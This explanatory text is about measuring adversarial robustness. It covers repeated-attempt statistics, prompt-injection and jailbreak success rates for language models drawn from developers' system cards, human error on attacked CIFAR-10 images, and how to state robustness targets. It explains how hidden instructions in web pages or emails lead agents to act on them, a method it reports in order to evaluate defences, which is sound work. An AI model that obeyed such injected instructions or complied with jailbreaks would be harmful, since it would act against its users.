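To defend against the original attack, KataGo's training run from December 2022 started 0.08% of its practice games, and later a few tenths of a percent, from positions based on that attack. The new networks defended well against the original adversary. But further adversary training produced an adversary that won 47% of its games against the May 2023 network, and a new one that used a different weakness won 91% against the December 2023 network. These figures do not show that the later network was weaker, because KataGo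 used different numbers of visits in the two tests and the last adversary did less well when KataGo searched more. According to *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, a human expert can reproduce the attacks.

Match results measure average strength, so a defender of KataGo can fairly say that it is superhuman on average and that nobody should have expected more. Someone who uses it to analyse ordinary games loses little from its weakness to adversaries. But the claim has to include the words "on average". They are easy to leave out because strong players also choose their moves in order to win, which makes a match look like a worst-case test. It isn't one, because those players look for moves that are good in general and don't search, as the adversaries did, for moves that one program answers badly.

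Repeated games increase the adversary's advantage. If the games are independent, even the adversary with a 47% win rate has a 96% chance of winning at least one of five games.

### When a second attempt helps

If every attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If an attacker draws a new test image at random for each attempt, a 1% success rate per attempt gives a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, and a 30% rate gives a 97% chance in ten.

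An attacker who needs to succeed on one particular image may gain nothing by trying again. Suppose an attack always works on 30% of images and never on the other 70%. The chance of success on a given image is then 30%, whether the attacker tries once or a thousand times. Robust error on CIFAR-10 works like this because its formula takes a maximum, which already amounts to unlimited attempts at each image. Running an attack again can raise the measured robust error, but not the true one.

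Most real systems lie between these extremes. If each target has its own success probability p per attempt, the share of targets broken within k attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^k over the targets. The table shows three systems, each with an average success rate of 1% per attempt.

| How success is spread over the targets | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every target has a 1% chance | 1% | 9.6% | 63% |
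| A tenth of the targets have a 10% chance, the rest none | 1% | 6.5% | 10% |
| One target in a hundred always fails, the rest never do | 1% | 1% | 1% |

For a given average vulnerability, the share of broken targets is highest when all targets are equally vulnerable. The independence formula therefore gives an upper limit for an attacker who makes the same kind of attempt each time, but an attacker who learns from failed attempts can exceed it.

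### Language models after 1, 10 and 200 attempts

A language model can answer the same request differently each time, so an attack that fails once may work on a second attempt. Most published figures concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in material the model reads during a task, such as a web page or an email. The attack succeeds if the model follows that instruction as if it had come from the user.

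Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reports several such figures in its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a report on the tests it ran on the model. It gives more in its 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, and VentureBeat quotes several from the card for Opus 4.6. Anthropic also charts results on ART, a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives attack success rates against Opus 4.5 of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100.

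The table compares these results with the independence formula. The coding, computer-use and browser rows are for models without added safeguards. The IPI benchmark replaced ART in Anthropic's reports once Claude models were scoring at or near the maximum. Where Anthropic reports the share of all attempts that succeeded, the table lists that share in the column for one attempt.

| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
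|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, ART | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, ART | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.5, coding, extended thinking | 0.3% | 200 | 45% | 10.0% |
| Sonnet 4.5, coding, standard thinking | 29.9% | 200 | 100% | 87.5% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 200 | 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.8, browser | 31.5% | 10 | 98% | 62.8% |
| Mythos 5, browser | 29.7% | 10 | 97% | 55.0% |
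| Opus 5, browser | 3.7% | 10 | 31% | 8.5% |
| Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7.1% |
| Opus 5, IPI | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, IPI | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |

Every measured figure lies between the one-attempt rate and the prediction for independent attempts. The closest to the running example is Mythos 5 in the browser test, where about 30% of attack attempts succeeded. If the ten attempts on each scenario had been independent, they would have broken 97% of the 129 scenarios, but they broke only 71, or 55%. Across those 71 scenarios, more than half of the attempts succeeded, while none succeeded in the other 58.

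Successful attacks on Opus 5 in computer use were even more concentrated. Anthropic made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios, and about 15 of the 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded. All of them were in the same scenario, where the success rate was about 7.5%. If those successes had been spread at random, about nine scenarios would have had at least one.

On ART, the first ten attempts against Opus 4.5 look almost independent, but the next 90 add far less than independence predicts, so extrapolating from ten attempts to 100 with the independence formula would have been badly wrong. This pattern would arise if 63% of the targets had a 7.5% chance of failing at each attempt and the other 37% never failed. That model gives attack success rates of 4.7%, 34.1% and 63.0% after one, ten and 100 attempts, compared with the measured 4.7%, 33.6% and 63%. Other mixtures could fit these three numbers equally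 well, and some of them would allow further successes after 1,000 attempts.

The relevant success rate depends on the kind of attack. Someone who wants to compromise one particular company's agent can keep trying, so the relevant figure is the share of scenarios broken within the likely number of attempts. Someone who puts a hidden instruction on a public web page makes one attempt against each agent that reads it, so the relevant figure is the share of attempts that succeed. If that share is 0.2%, the page would compromise 20 of 10,000 agents on average. But agents running the same model tend to fail together, so the page might compromise none of them or thousands.

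A safeguard can lower the share of attempts that succeed without lowering the number of scenarios that attackers break. Anthropic tested detectors that check material before the model acts on it. In coding tests of Mythos 5, the detectors lowered the share of successful attempts from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11 out of 40, possibly by chance. For Opus 5, Anthropic's strongest set of safeguards reduced the number of broken browser scenarios from 11 to none.

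The 1,290 browser attempts, none of which succeeded, consisted of ten attempts at each of 129 scenarios. Ten attempts at one scenario provide little evidence about the others, so it is safer to treat the sample size as 129 than as 1,290. If those scenarios were a random sample of real situations, the result would show with 95% confidence only that the attacker could break fewer than 2.3% of such situations in ten attempts.

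Anthropic describes its adaptive tests as generous to the attacker, who can practise on the same scenarios used in the test. A real attacker usually doesn't know the target system and risks detection with each attempt. But the Opus 4.5 card warns that determined attackers with enough time would probably succeed more often than attackers do on the ART benchmark.

### Why attack success rates are hard to compare

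In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates do not support the conclusions drawn from them. They study jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model comply with a request it should refuse. The name "attack success rate" is misleading here because most studies count the share of requests that eventually succeed, not the share of attempts. A researcher can raise the rate simply by allowing more attempts.

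One paper that Chouldechova and colleagues examined reported an attack success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for an older one on the same model. The 89% was the share of requests for which at least one of 392 responses was harmful, while the 31% was based on a single response per request. If each response had a 1% chance of being harmful, 392 independent responses would include at least one harmful response 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to testing a new medical treatment by comparing its two-year survival rate with the old treatment's three-year rate.

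They also tested plain repetition. They asked a Llama 2 model for 50 responses to each of 160 unmodified requests from another study, and this succeeded on 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in that other study had scored 88% on the same model, and many of the others had scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges to decide what counted as a success, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Still, a new method deserves credit only if it beats plain repetition with the same number of attempts.

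Two tests can have the same average success rate per attempt and very different results after many attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 49 responses to each of 100 requests under each of 49 model settings. The one-attempt rate stayed near 20% under most settings, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once varied widely. That share was highest under settings where fewer requests had almost no chance of success, as in the earlier table of three systems with an average of 1%.

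A high success rate is also weak evidence about safety when the requests are harmless or don't clearly break the developer's policy. In the study with 160 requests, models complied with 31% to 52% of them before any attack. Some of the requests were harmless, such as a question about using adult dating apps. Of the ten in the political activities category, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one clearly broke the developer's policy, seven were borderline and two clearly did not break it.

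The judge, usually another program, introduces a further error:

measured rate = true rate × share of real successes recognised + (1 − true rate) × share of failures wrongly counted

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems each have a true success rate of 50%, and a judge labels 80% of each system's responses correctly. The measured success rates are 46% and 60%. For the first system, the judge recognises 76% of the real successes and wrongly counts 16% of the failures as successes. For the second, these figures are 90% and 30%. Equal judge accuracy on both systems is therefore not enough for a fair comparison.

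Repeated attempts can magnify a judge's mistakes. Suppose a model never complies, but the judge wrongly counts 1% of its refusals as successes. If those mistakes are independent, the model will seem to have failed on about 63% of the requests after 100 attempts at each.

Even figures from one developer may not be comparable over time. In the browser test for Opus 4.5, Anthropic allowed 100 attempts per environment, counted only the attacks the model encountered, and used a language model as the judge. Anthropic said this judge might report false successes. For Opus 5, it allowed ten attempts in each of 129 environments, chose environments where the model always saw the attack, and checked the outcome with a program. A change in the success rate between the two tests could come from any of these differences.

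Published attack success rates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol range from about 0.05% to 20%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that OpenAI measured about 0.05% for direct attacks by users and 3.77% for instructions hidden in other material. Anthropic measured 3.1% for hidden instructions after one attempt and 20.0% within 15 attempts. These figures can all be correct because they cover different attacks and different numbers of attempts.

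Some models can be ranked even when the attempt limits differ. On the IPI benchmark, attackers succeeded 3.1% of the time with one attempt against Sol and 2.0% of the time with 15 attempts against Opus 5. Extra attempts can only raise the success rate, so Sol would also have been more vulnerable under an equal limit. The other test conditions still have to match. Anthropic tested its own models without added safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have included safeguards. It also warns that the result for Gemini 3.1 Pro is not directly comparable, because the attacks came from a competition in which that model was a target.

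Readers often lack the information for such checks. VentureBeat compared developers' safety documents in 2026 and found that Anthropic published prompt-injection rates for several numbers of attempts, while OpenAI gave a single score and Google and Meta gave no multi-attempt results.

People who repeat a result may also leave out the number of attempts. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Gray Swan found that attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives the same percentages as attack success rates without mentioning the 15 attacks. If every attack on a given target has the same chance of success, the average rate for a single attack could be from 0.16% to 2.3% for the Google model and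 from 17% to 94.3% for the Nvidia one. A reader who takes the published figures as single-attack rates could therefore overstate the risk per attack by a factor of up to 15 for the Google model and up to five for the Nvidia one.

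## How people score on the same attacked images

A robust error of 0% on CIFAR-10 is a sensible standard only if people would keep the original label under every permitted change. If a permitted change makes a horse look like a dog, a model that answers "dog" gives the same answer as people would, but that answer counts as an error.

### A human score of about 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues looked for such cases among the 2,629 test images that their model got wrong under AutoAttack, where its robust accuracy was 73.71%. Three members of the group labelled the attacked images in batches of 100, at home or in the office, over several days. For each image they chose one of the ten classes and marked their confidence as high or low. They then labelled the unaltered versions. GPT-4, an OpenAI model that accepts images, also labelled the attacked images.

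On average, the three people chose the original label for 63.7% of the attacked images, and GPT-4 chose it for 44.1%. To get a score for the whole test set, Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would also get the other 7,371 images right:

estimated human accuracy = (7,371 + 0.637 × 2,629) / 10,000 = 90.46%

The same sum gives 85.31% for GPT-4.

Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four raters chose the original label, or if one chose it with high confidence. That left 727 invalid images. In about 280 of these (39%), most raters gave the same wrong answer as the model, for example because a horse had acquired the features of a dog. The rest no longer showed any clear object.

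| | All 10,000 images | Without the 727 invalid images |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| Average person (estimated) | 90.46% | 96.46% |

The model scores about 17 points below people in both columns. Invalid images may explain much of people's error, but they don't explain why the model does worse.

### How far the human estimate can be trusted

The comparison favours people because the attack was aimed at the model, and an attack designed for human eyes could only lower the human score. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their figures show how visible the correct class remains in these images, not how well people would do if attacked directly. In the terms used for networks, the model faced a white-box attack and the people faced a transfer attack.

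The 7,371 images that the raters never saw under attack are another reason to expect a lower score. If people mislabelled 2% of them, the estimate would fall from 90.5% to 89.0%.

Some of the human error would occur even without the attack. The 2,629 images are unusually hard, since they include the roughly 630 that the model mislabels even unaltered, and some of those are wrongly labeled in the dataset. The raters' average accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the unaltered ones. They therefore got only 85% to 89% of the unaltered ones right, depending on whether the 25% is a relative fall or a fall in percentage points. Their mistakes on unaltered images alone would account for three or four of the 9.5 points of estimated human error.

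Three colleagues from one laboratory are also a small and unusual sample. They knew the dataset, and they saw the unaltered pictures after the attacked ones, which may have helped them label the unaltered ones. Their thousands of labels give a precise average for these three people but little information about how much other people would differ from them.

The higher scores in the last column depend on how Bartoldson and colleagues removed invalid images. They looked only among the model's errors and removed images that raters had failed on, which was bound to raise both the model's score and the human average. They also dropped the whole photograph when only one altered version of it was known to be invalid, although another permitted change might fool the model and leave the subject easy to recognize. If the attacker could make only valid changes, the model's measured accuracy on all 10,000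 images would be between 73.71% and 80.98%, depending on how many of the 727 dropped photographs have a valid change that fools the model.

Bartoldson and colleagues describe roughly 10% of the attacked images as invalid, but that figure is the average person's estimated error. Under their own rule for validity, 7.3% of the test set is invalid. The evidence is strongest for the about 280 images where most of the people and the model agreed on a class other than the original label, though a few of those labels may have been wrong before the attack.

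### The scaling limit

Bartoldson and colleagues arrived at a similar figure for networks by another route. They trained models of different sizes on different amounts of generated data and fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts the result of larger training runs. With training images of perfect quality, one version of the formula is

loss = 6.69 / N^0.24 + 9.89 / D^0.23 + 0.48

where N is the number of weights in the network and D is the number of training images. A second fit converts this loss into accuracy under attack:

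accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss

As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero but the 0.48 remains, so accuracy cannot rise above about 89.8%. Another version of the scaling law has a constant of 0.52, which gives a limit of 86.8%. The first version also allows for imperfect training images, and with images from one of the best generators in the study, the constant is 0.56 and the limit is about 84%. These limits are for accuracy under an attack that typically gives scores about one point higher than AutoAttack does.

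Progress towards the limit is slow because the exponents are small. Halving the first term takes a network 18 times as large, and halving the second takes 20 times as many images. Computation grows with network size multiplied by the number of images, so halving both terms takes about 370 times as much. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. Their best model took a little over 10^21 operations, about a billionth of that.

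The figure of 10^30 depends heavily on the human score. If people scored 88%, the formula above would give about 10^28 operations. At 90.46%, the published estimate of the human score, no amount of computation would be enough, because that score is slightly above the formula's limit. The 10^30 figure is good evidence that enlarging the present method is a hopeless way to close the gap, but it could easily be wrong by several orders of magnitude.

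The agreement between the two limits is only weak evidence for either, though Bartoldson and colleagues take it as support for both. The limit for networks comes from one family of architectures and one training method, and it extends the fitted curves about 16 points beyond the best score at the time. A better method could have a different limit. The human figure includes errors on unaltered pictures and comes from only three people. Invalid images could still contribute to both limits, since Bartoldson and colleagues found that the weaker attack used in training can also turn a picture of a horse into something between a horse and a dog. Their model still leads the public leaderboard, which is consistent with slow progress but doesn't show where progress would stop.

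### Fooling a person or changing the picture

Experiments on human vision show more directly how small changes affect people. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, showed 38 people photographs for about a fifteenth of a second, followed by a burst of random patterns, and asked them to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog. They altered some of the photographs by up to 32 steps per value to fool ten networks. As a control, they turned the same alteration upside down before adding it, which kept its size but made it almost harmless to networks.

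People made more mistakes when the alteration was the right way up than when it was upside down, although the evidence was weaker for spiders and snakes than for pets or vegetables. In another test, viewers had to choose between two wrong answers, such as "cat" or "dog" for an aeroplane altered towards "dog". They chose the attack's target class more often than chance, so the alterations did more than blur the picture.

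Elsayed and colleagues argue that they fooled the viewers without changing what the pictures showed, because people with unlimited time generally still saw the original class. Human robust error is meaningful only if the correct answer comes from a better judgment than the viewer's own, such as that of people with plenty of time. If the true class were whatever a viewer answered, the error would be zero by definition.

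Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, found much larger effects on people by attacking adversarially trained networks. They recruited 119 people online, showed each picture for a fifth of a second and asked which of nine kinds of animal it contained. At an ℓ2 budget of 30, about 90% of the answers no longer matched the original class. When the attack targeted a particular animal, people chose that animal 60% of the time, against 11% by chance. Alterations of the same size made with a standard network had very little effect.

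Those alterations were large by leaderboard standards. A length of 30 is about five times the ImageNet leaderboard's limit of 6.1, and spread evenly over a picture it changes each value by about 20 steps. Even with the most effective network, the share of people who chose the intended animal reached 10% only at a budget of about 9, which is still above the limit. The 90% therefore can't be read as human error on a standard benchmark.

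The same experiment offers a fairer comparison than the CIFAR-10 study because neither the people nor the network being compared was the direct target of the attack. Gaziv and colleagues altered the pictures using one adversarially trained network, then tested them on people and on a second network of the same type. People needed roughly twice as large a change to be misled as often. The second network was at some disadvantage because it shared its design and training method with the attacked one, but the result suggests that people are more robust than such a network, but not immune.

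Viewing times between 0.1 and 0.8 seconds made little difference to these results. By the standard of Elsayed and colleagues, if people with unlimited time also saw the new animal, the alteration would have changed the true class, and the viewers would have made no mistake. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) proposes a stricter definition of an adversarial example for people, which excludes hard images, ambiguous images and visual illusions. By that definition, the CIFAR-10 pictures with no clear object are evidence of a faulty test, not of an adversarial weakness in human vision.

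Weaker effects can appear even when people have unlimited time. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, participants saw two almost identical versions of a picture and chose the one that looked more like a given class. The alterations biased their choices. Google DeepMind (2024), whose researchers took part in the work, presents this as a similarity between human and machine vision. But a person can choose one version as slightly more cat-like and still label both as a vase, so the bias doesn't necessarily lower people's scores on a labelling test.

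Other studies tested whether people can predict the label a machine would give. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* suggests that they often can. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that agreement between people and machines was weak, varied across people and images, and dropped almost to chance once the experimenters controlled the choice of images and answers. Neither study measured human robust error, because someone who guesses that a machine would call a daisy a jaguar still knows that it is a daisy.

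### Models that keep their answer too long

Invalid images can also make a model look better than it is. If the altered picture now shows a dog and the model still answers "horse", the test counts a correct answer. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, study this fault, which they call excessive invariance. Write O(x) for the class that people see in an image x. Starting from an image that the model classifies correctly, an attacker exploits the fault with a change δ for which

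f(x + δ) = f(x), O(x + δ) ≠ O(x) and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The altered image must still show a recognisable class. Here the true class changes and the model's answer does not.

The researchers tested the idea on MNIST. A program searched for the nearest digit of another class, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and moved the original towards it as far as the budget allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 random digits by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of original and altered digits. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of the people who saw a digit agreed on a new label.

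| ℓ∞ budget | Success of the program | Success by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

One published network had a certified accuracy of 87% at a budget of 0.4. It gave the original label for 96% of the digits altered by the program but agreed with people on only 63% of them. On the hand-altered digits, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed that the network would keep answering "3" even when the alteration had turned the digit into a 5.

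These counts also limit the robust accuracy of a perfect classifier. If 88% of digits can be changed into another class within the budget, a classifier that always agrees with people can score at most 12% against the original labels, so a certified accuracy of 87% indicates a defect. At the more usual budget of 0.3, the hand-altered digits imply a limit of about 74%, although that figure comes from only 50 digits. The MNIST network that Croce and Hein tested had a certified accuracy of 93% at that budget, so it probably keeps its original answer on about a fifth of the digits after people would change theirs.

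Training for robustness seems to make this fault worse. Tramèr and colleagues measured how often several networks gave the new label to the program's successful attacks at 0.4. An undefended network did so for 51% of the digits, compared with 8% for Binary-ABS, a network whose measured robust accuracy at that budget was 60%.

On CIFAR-10, the usual budget is smaller relative to the differences between classes. Tramèr and colleagues suspected excessive invariance mainly in defences built for 32 steps, and cite an earlier study in which changes of 25 steps reliably misled people. The pictures that Bartoldson and colleagues judged invalid suggest that the problem starts by 8 steps for some photographs.

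A 2020 proposal for a "genuine adversarial accuracy" is meant to correct both faults. It lets the attacker move an image only to points that are closer to the original than to any other image in the dataset. A program that copies the label of the nearest known image then gets the highest possible score on that dataset, and a model gains nothing from keeping its answer the same at points closer to another image.

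On CIFAR-10, this rule would do little about the invalid images. The closest training images of different classes that Yang and colleagues found were 54 steps apart. An image altered by at most 8 steps therefore stays much closer to its original than to any known image of another class, even when people see another class in it. More generally, Tramèr and colleagues prove that any distance measure that always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes would itself solve the classification task, because a program could label every image by its nearest example. The tester needs human judgment, or something as good, to decide which changes are valid.

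### If a tenth of the attacked images are invalid

Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 attacked images in the running example no longer show their original class. A person who always named what the picture now showed would have a robust error of at least 10% by the original labels. Subtracting that 10% from the model's 30% gives the model's real error, 20%, only if the model gave the new class for all 1,000 invalid images.

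If the model's answer differs from the original label on m of the invalid images, dropping them all leaves

robust error on valid images = (3,000 − m) / 9,000

The tester could instead keep the invalid images and relabel them with the class that people now see. The last column of the table shows the result, assuming that each invalid image clearly shows a new class and that the model predicts that class whenever it doesn't predict the original label.

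| Invalid images counted as errors (m) | Original labels | Invalid images dropped | Invalid images relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30% | 22.2% | 20% |
| 300 | 30% | 30.0% | 34% |
| 0 | 30% | 33.3% | 40% |

In the first row, the invalid images made the model look worse than it was. In the last row, they hid 1,000 errors, because the model kept its old answer on every image that had changed class. Dropping invalid images doesn't change the error rate if they are as common among the model's errors as among its correct answers, as in the middle row.

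The CIFAR-10 study resembles the first row only because the only attacked images its raters saw were the ones the model got wrong. To find out which row is closest to the truth, a tester would also have to alter the images the model gets right, try to change what people see in them, and show people the results.

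## Stating a target for calling a model robust

Removing the invalid images gives a fairer error rate, but calling a model robust also requires a target, stated so that an experiment could show that the model misses it. Carlini and colleagues treat this as an ordinary requirement of science and point out that claims about defences often fail to meet it. For example, if a developer claims that "the model is 70% robust" and an attacker reduces its accuracy to 20% by rotating the pictures, the developer can reply that the 70% was never meant to cover rotation.

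### What a checkable claim names

The table shows what "70% robust" means for the model in the running example, which made 3,000 errors under attack and 100 without an attack on the same 10,000 images.

| What the claim must name | Running example |
|---|---|
| Task | Give photographs like those in the CIFAR-10 test set one of ten labels |
| Permitted changes | Up to 8/255 to each pixel value of a randomly drawn image |
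| Attacker's knowledge and attempts | Knows the whole model and may try any number of changes to each image |
| Error that counts | Any label except the original one |
| Threshold | At most 31% of images |
| Confidence | 95%, for the random draw of images |
| Clean accuracy kept | At least 98.8% |

The claim is that an attacker who knows the whole model and may change each pixel value by up to 8/255 can make it mislabel at most 31% of such photographs, and that the model mislabels at most 1.2% of unaltered ones. These thresholds are slightly higher than the measured 30% and 1% because the error rates might have been higher on another 10,000 images. The upper 95% confidence limits are 30.8% and 1.2%.

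Those limits account only for chance in sampling the images. The claim covers every permitted change, but the evidence comes only from the attacks that have been tried, so the developer should list them. If a better attack later defeated 3,200 of the same images, the lower 95% limit would be 31.2% and the claim would be false. Misclassifying a rotated horse would not refute the claim, because rotation is not a permitted change. Carlini and colleagues apply the same rule to researchers who attack a defence. If its developers claim resistance to ℓ2 changes of up to 1.5, a successful ℓ∞ attack may show that the defence is of little use, but it doesn't disprove the claim.

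A model's error rate can depend heavily on which mistakes are counted. An attacker who writes malware wants the detector to pass a malicious program as harmless, and may not care whether it flags harmless programs as malicious. Suppose a tenth of the test files are malicious and the attacker gets all of them through. If the detector makes no other mistakes, its error rate is 10% over all files but 100% on the malicious ones.

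Carlini and colleagues assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, following Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography. They let the defender keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and an attacker can't work it out by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input can meet both conditions. A fixed list of random numbers added to every output fails the second, because an attacker can find the list by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

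### Six candidate targets

The most natural target is a robust error equal to the clean error, because an attacker would then gain nothing and nobody would have to defend an arbitrary threshold. The target also needs a minimum clean accuracy, since a program that answers "cat" to everything has equal robust and clean error while being wrong 90% of the time. Equal error also requires the model to keep the original label on any image that a permitted change has turned into something else, and no attack can confirm that a model meets the target.

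Requiring a model to match human accuracy avoids setting an impossible target. This suits research into how far machines fall short of human abilities, one of three reasons that Carlini and colleagues give for studying defences. The other two are protecting against a real attacker and testing how a system behaves in the worst conditions. But human accuracy is uncertain, since the estimate of about 90% on CIFAR-10 comes from three people looking at images altered to fool a network. A network and a person can also pose different risks at the same error rate. Ten copies of a deterministic network will all make the same mistake on a doctored picture, while ten human reviewers will often disagree.

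No later attack can overturn a certified accuracy at a stated budget, which makes it a strong target, but proofs succeed only for small budgets. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (FAR.AI, 2023) gives the example of DensePure, which had the best certified accuracy on ImageNet in 2022. That accuracy fell from 77.8% to 54.6% when the budget tripled. A developer could therefore meet almost any minimum percentage by choosing a small enough budget. At a large budget, a high score may only mean that the model keeps its answer after the picture has been changed enough to belong to a different class.

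Someone who runs a live service may care more about what an attack costs. Let each attempt cost the attacker k and succeed with probability p, independently of the others. A success then costs k/p on average, and attacking loses money if

p < k / gain from one success

If an attempt costs $1 and a success brings in $1,000, the success rate has to stay below 0.1% to make attacks unprofitable. People judge ordinary software in a similar way. FAR.AI notes that most major operating systems almost certainly contain flaws that would let an outsider take control, but most attackers can't find them. It says that exploiting a machine-learning system, by contrast, is often alarmingly easy.

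The objection to a target based on attack effort is that an attacker may need to discover an attack only once. FAR.AI's researchers trained an adversary against the Go program KataGo with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. That is still a lot of computation, but human experts later learned to play the same kind of attack without a computer's help. A target should therefore state the effort needed to repeat a known attack as well as the effort needed to find a new one.

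Several of the attack success rates that developers published for language models in 2026 include the number of attempts, as a robustness target should. For example, Anthropic reported a rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts for Claude Opus 5. To turn this measurement into a target, the company would have to say beforehand what rate would stop a release.

Brown and colleagues want systems that never make confident mistakes, whether by accident or under attack. This target suits a system that can check with its user. A home assistant that is unsure who should receive a private message can ask, but one that is confidently wrong will send it to the wrong person. Brown and colleagues concede that the target may be achievable only on tasks with unambiguous answers. They also allow a model to abstain on every attacked input, so an attacker who can't cause a mistake may still be able to stop the system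 from working. This matters little for a home assistant, but a car that repeatedly abstains from judging whether the road is clear is of little use and may be unsafe.

FAR.AI's own target is the most lenient. It would consider adversarial robustness solved if nobody could practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. It would accept bounded losses. For example, an attacker might permanently trick a system into giving up 10% more in a trade, or temporarily divert most of its resources, provided no lasting harm resulted and the attacker eventually ran out of tricks. Even so, FAR.AI gave subjective estimates of only a 20% chance of meeting this standard before AI transforms society and a 35% chance of never meeting it.

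This target is attractive because it concerns harm, which backups and human checks outside the model can also limit. But it is hard to test, because someone has to decide what counts as a catastrophe and trace how an error could lead to one. An error that seems to cause limited harm may go on to cause more. FAR.AI worries most about models that help to train or check other models. If a model is rewarded during training based on a second model's judgments, training searches for inputs that the second model misjudges, and may find the same weakness repeatedly.

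The running example misses the first target by 29 points. It would also fail to match people if the 90% estimate is roughly right. Its two error rates aren't enough to judge it on the last target, since 30% error might be harmless in a photo album and disastrous at a border crossing.

### The cheaper of two models

An operator who has to choose between existing models can avoid a universal target and compare expected costs. Take the best standard CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison, with 0.5% clean error, and assume that it fails on every attacked image. The alternative is MeanSparse, the most robust model there, with 6.4% clean error and 24.7% robust error. Let q be the share of inputs that attackers alter, and let an error under attack cost c times as much as an ordinary one. Per 100 inputs, counted in ordinary errors,

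cost of standard model = (1 − q) × 0.5 + q × c × 100

cost of robust model = (1 − q) × 6.4 + q × c × 24.7

The robust model makes 5.9 more errors per 100 unaltered inputs and 75.3 fewer per 100 attacked ones. It is cheaper when

q × c × 75.3 > (1 − q) × 5.9

and solving for q gives

q > 5.9 / (5.9 + 75.3 × c)

| Cost of an error under attack, relative to an ordinary one | Share of attacked inputs above which the robust model is cheaper |
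|---|---|
| 0.1 | 43.9% |
| 1 | 7.3% |
| 10 | 0.78% |
| 100 | 0.078% |

If errors on clean and attacked images are equally bad, the better model is the one that makes fewer errors in total. On 10,000 images a day, the standard model makes about 548 errors and the robust model about 732 if 5% of the images are attacked. If 10% are attacked, the standard model makes about 1,045 errors and the robust model about 823.

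Adding a third model, MixedNUTS, changes the choice. It combines a standard and a robust network, and has 4.8% clean error and 30.3% robust error. If all errors count equally, the standard model is best when up to 5.8% of inputs are attacked, MixedNUTS between 5.8% and 22%, and MeanSparse above 22%. A further attack raised MeanSparse's robust error to 26.9%. With that figure, the attacked share above which MeanSparse is better than the standard model rises only from 7.3% to 7.5%, but the share above which it is better than MixedNUTS rises from 22% to 32%. Small errors in measured robustness therefore affect the choice between two robust models much more than the choice between a robust model and a standard one.

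The assumption of 100% error also needs checking, because it describes an attacker who knows the whole model. Under Dong and colleagues' transfer attack, the undefended network made no more errors than the adversarially trained one, and it made fewer on clean images. Against that attacker, no value of q or c would justify choosing the adversarially trained network.

### When attackers respond to the choice

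The calculation treats q as fixed, but attackers can react to the model they face. Suppose they alter 10% of the inputs to the standard model but only 1% of the inputs to the robust one, because most attacks on the robust model fail. If all errors count equally, the robust model is better, with an overall error of 6.6% compared with 10.5% for the standard model.

A comparison of the two models should use the attack rate each would attract, but the operator can observe only the rate for the model in use. An operator using the robust model, for example, would see attacks on only 1% of inputs. Putting that rate into the formula gives 1.5% error for the standard model, which seems to justify switching to it, but attacks would rise to 10% after the switch.

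Attackers may also respond by making more attempts. An attacker who needs to get 100 altered images a day past the classifier has to submit 100 to the standard model and about 405 to the robust one. If the attacker can easily make the extra attempts, the robust model prevents none of these errors and adds its own on clean images. If the attacker can find one mistake and repeat it, both models fail nearly every time and the advantage of 75.3 points disappears. The calculation is therefore most reliable when attackers can't choose the image, get few attempts, and would attack either model about equally often.

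### Expected Viable Performance

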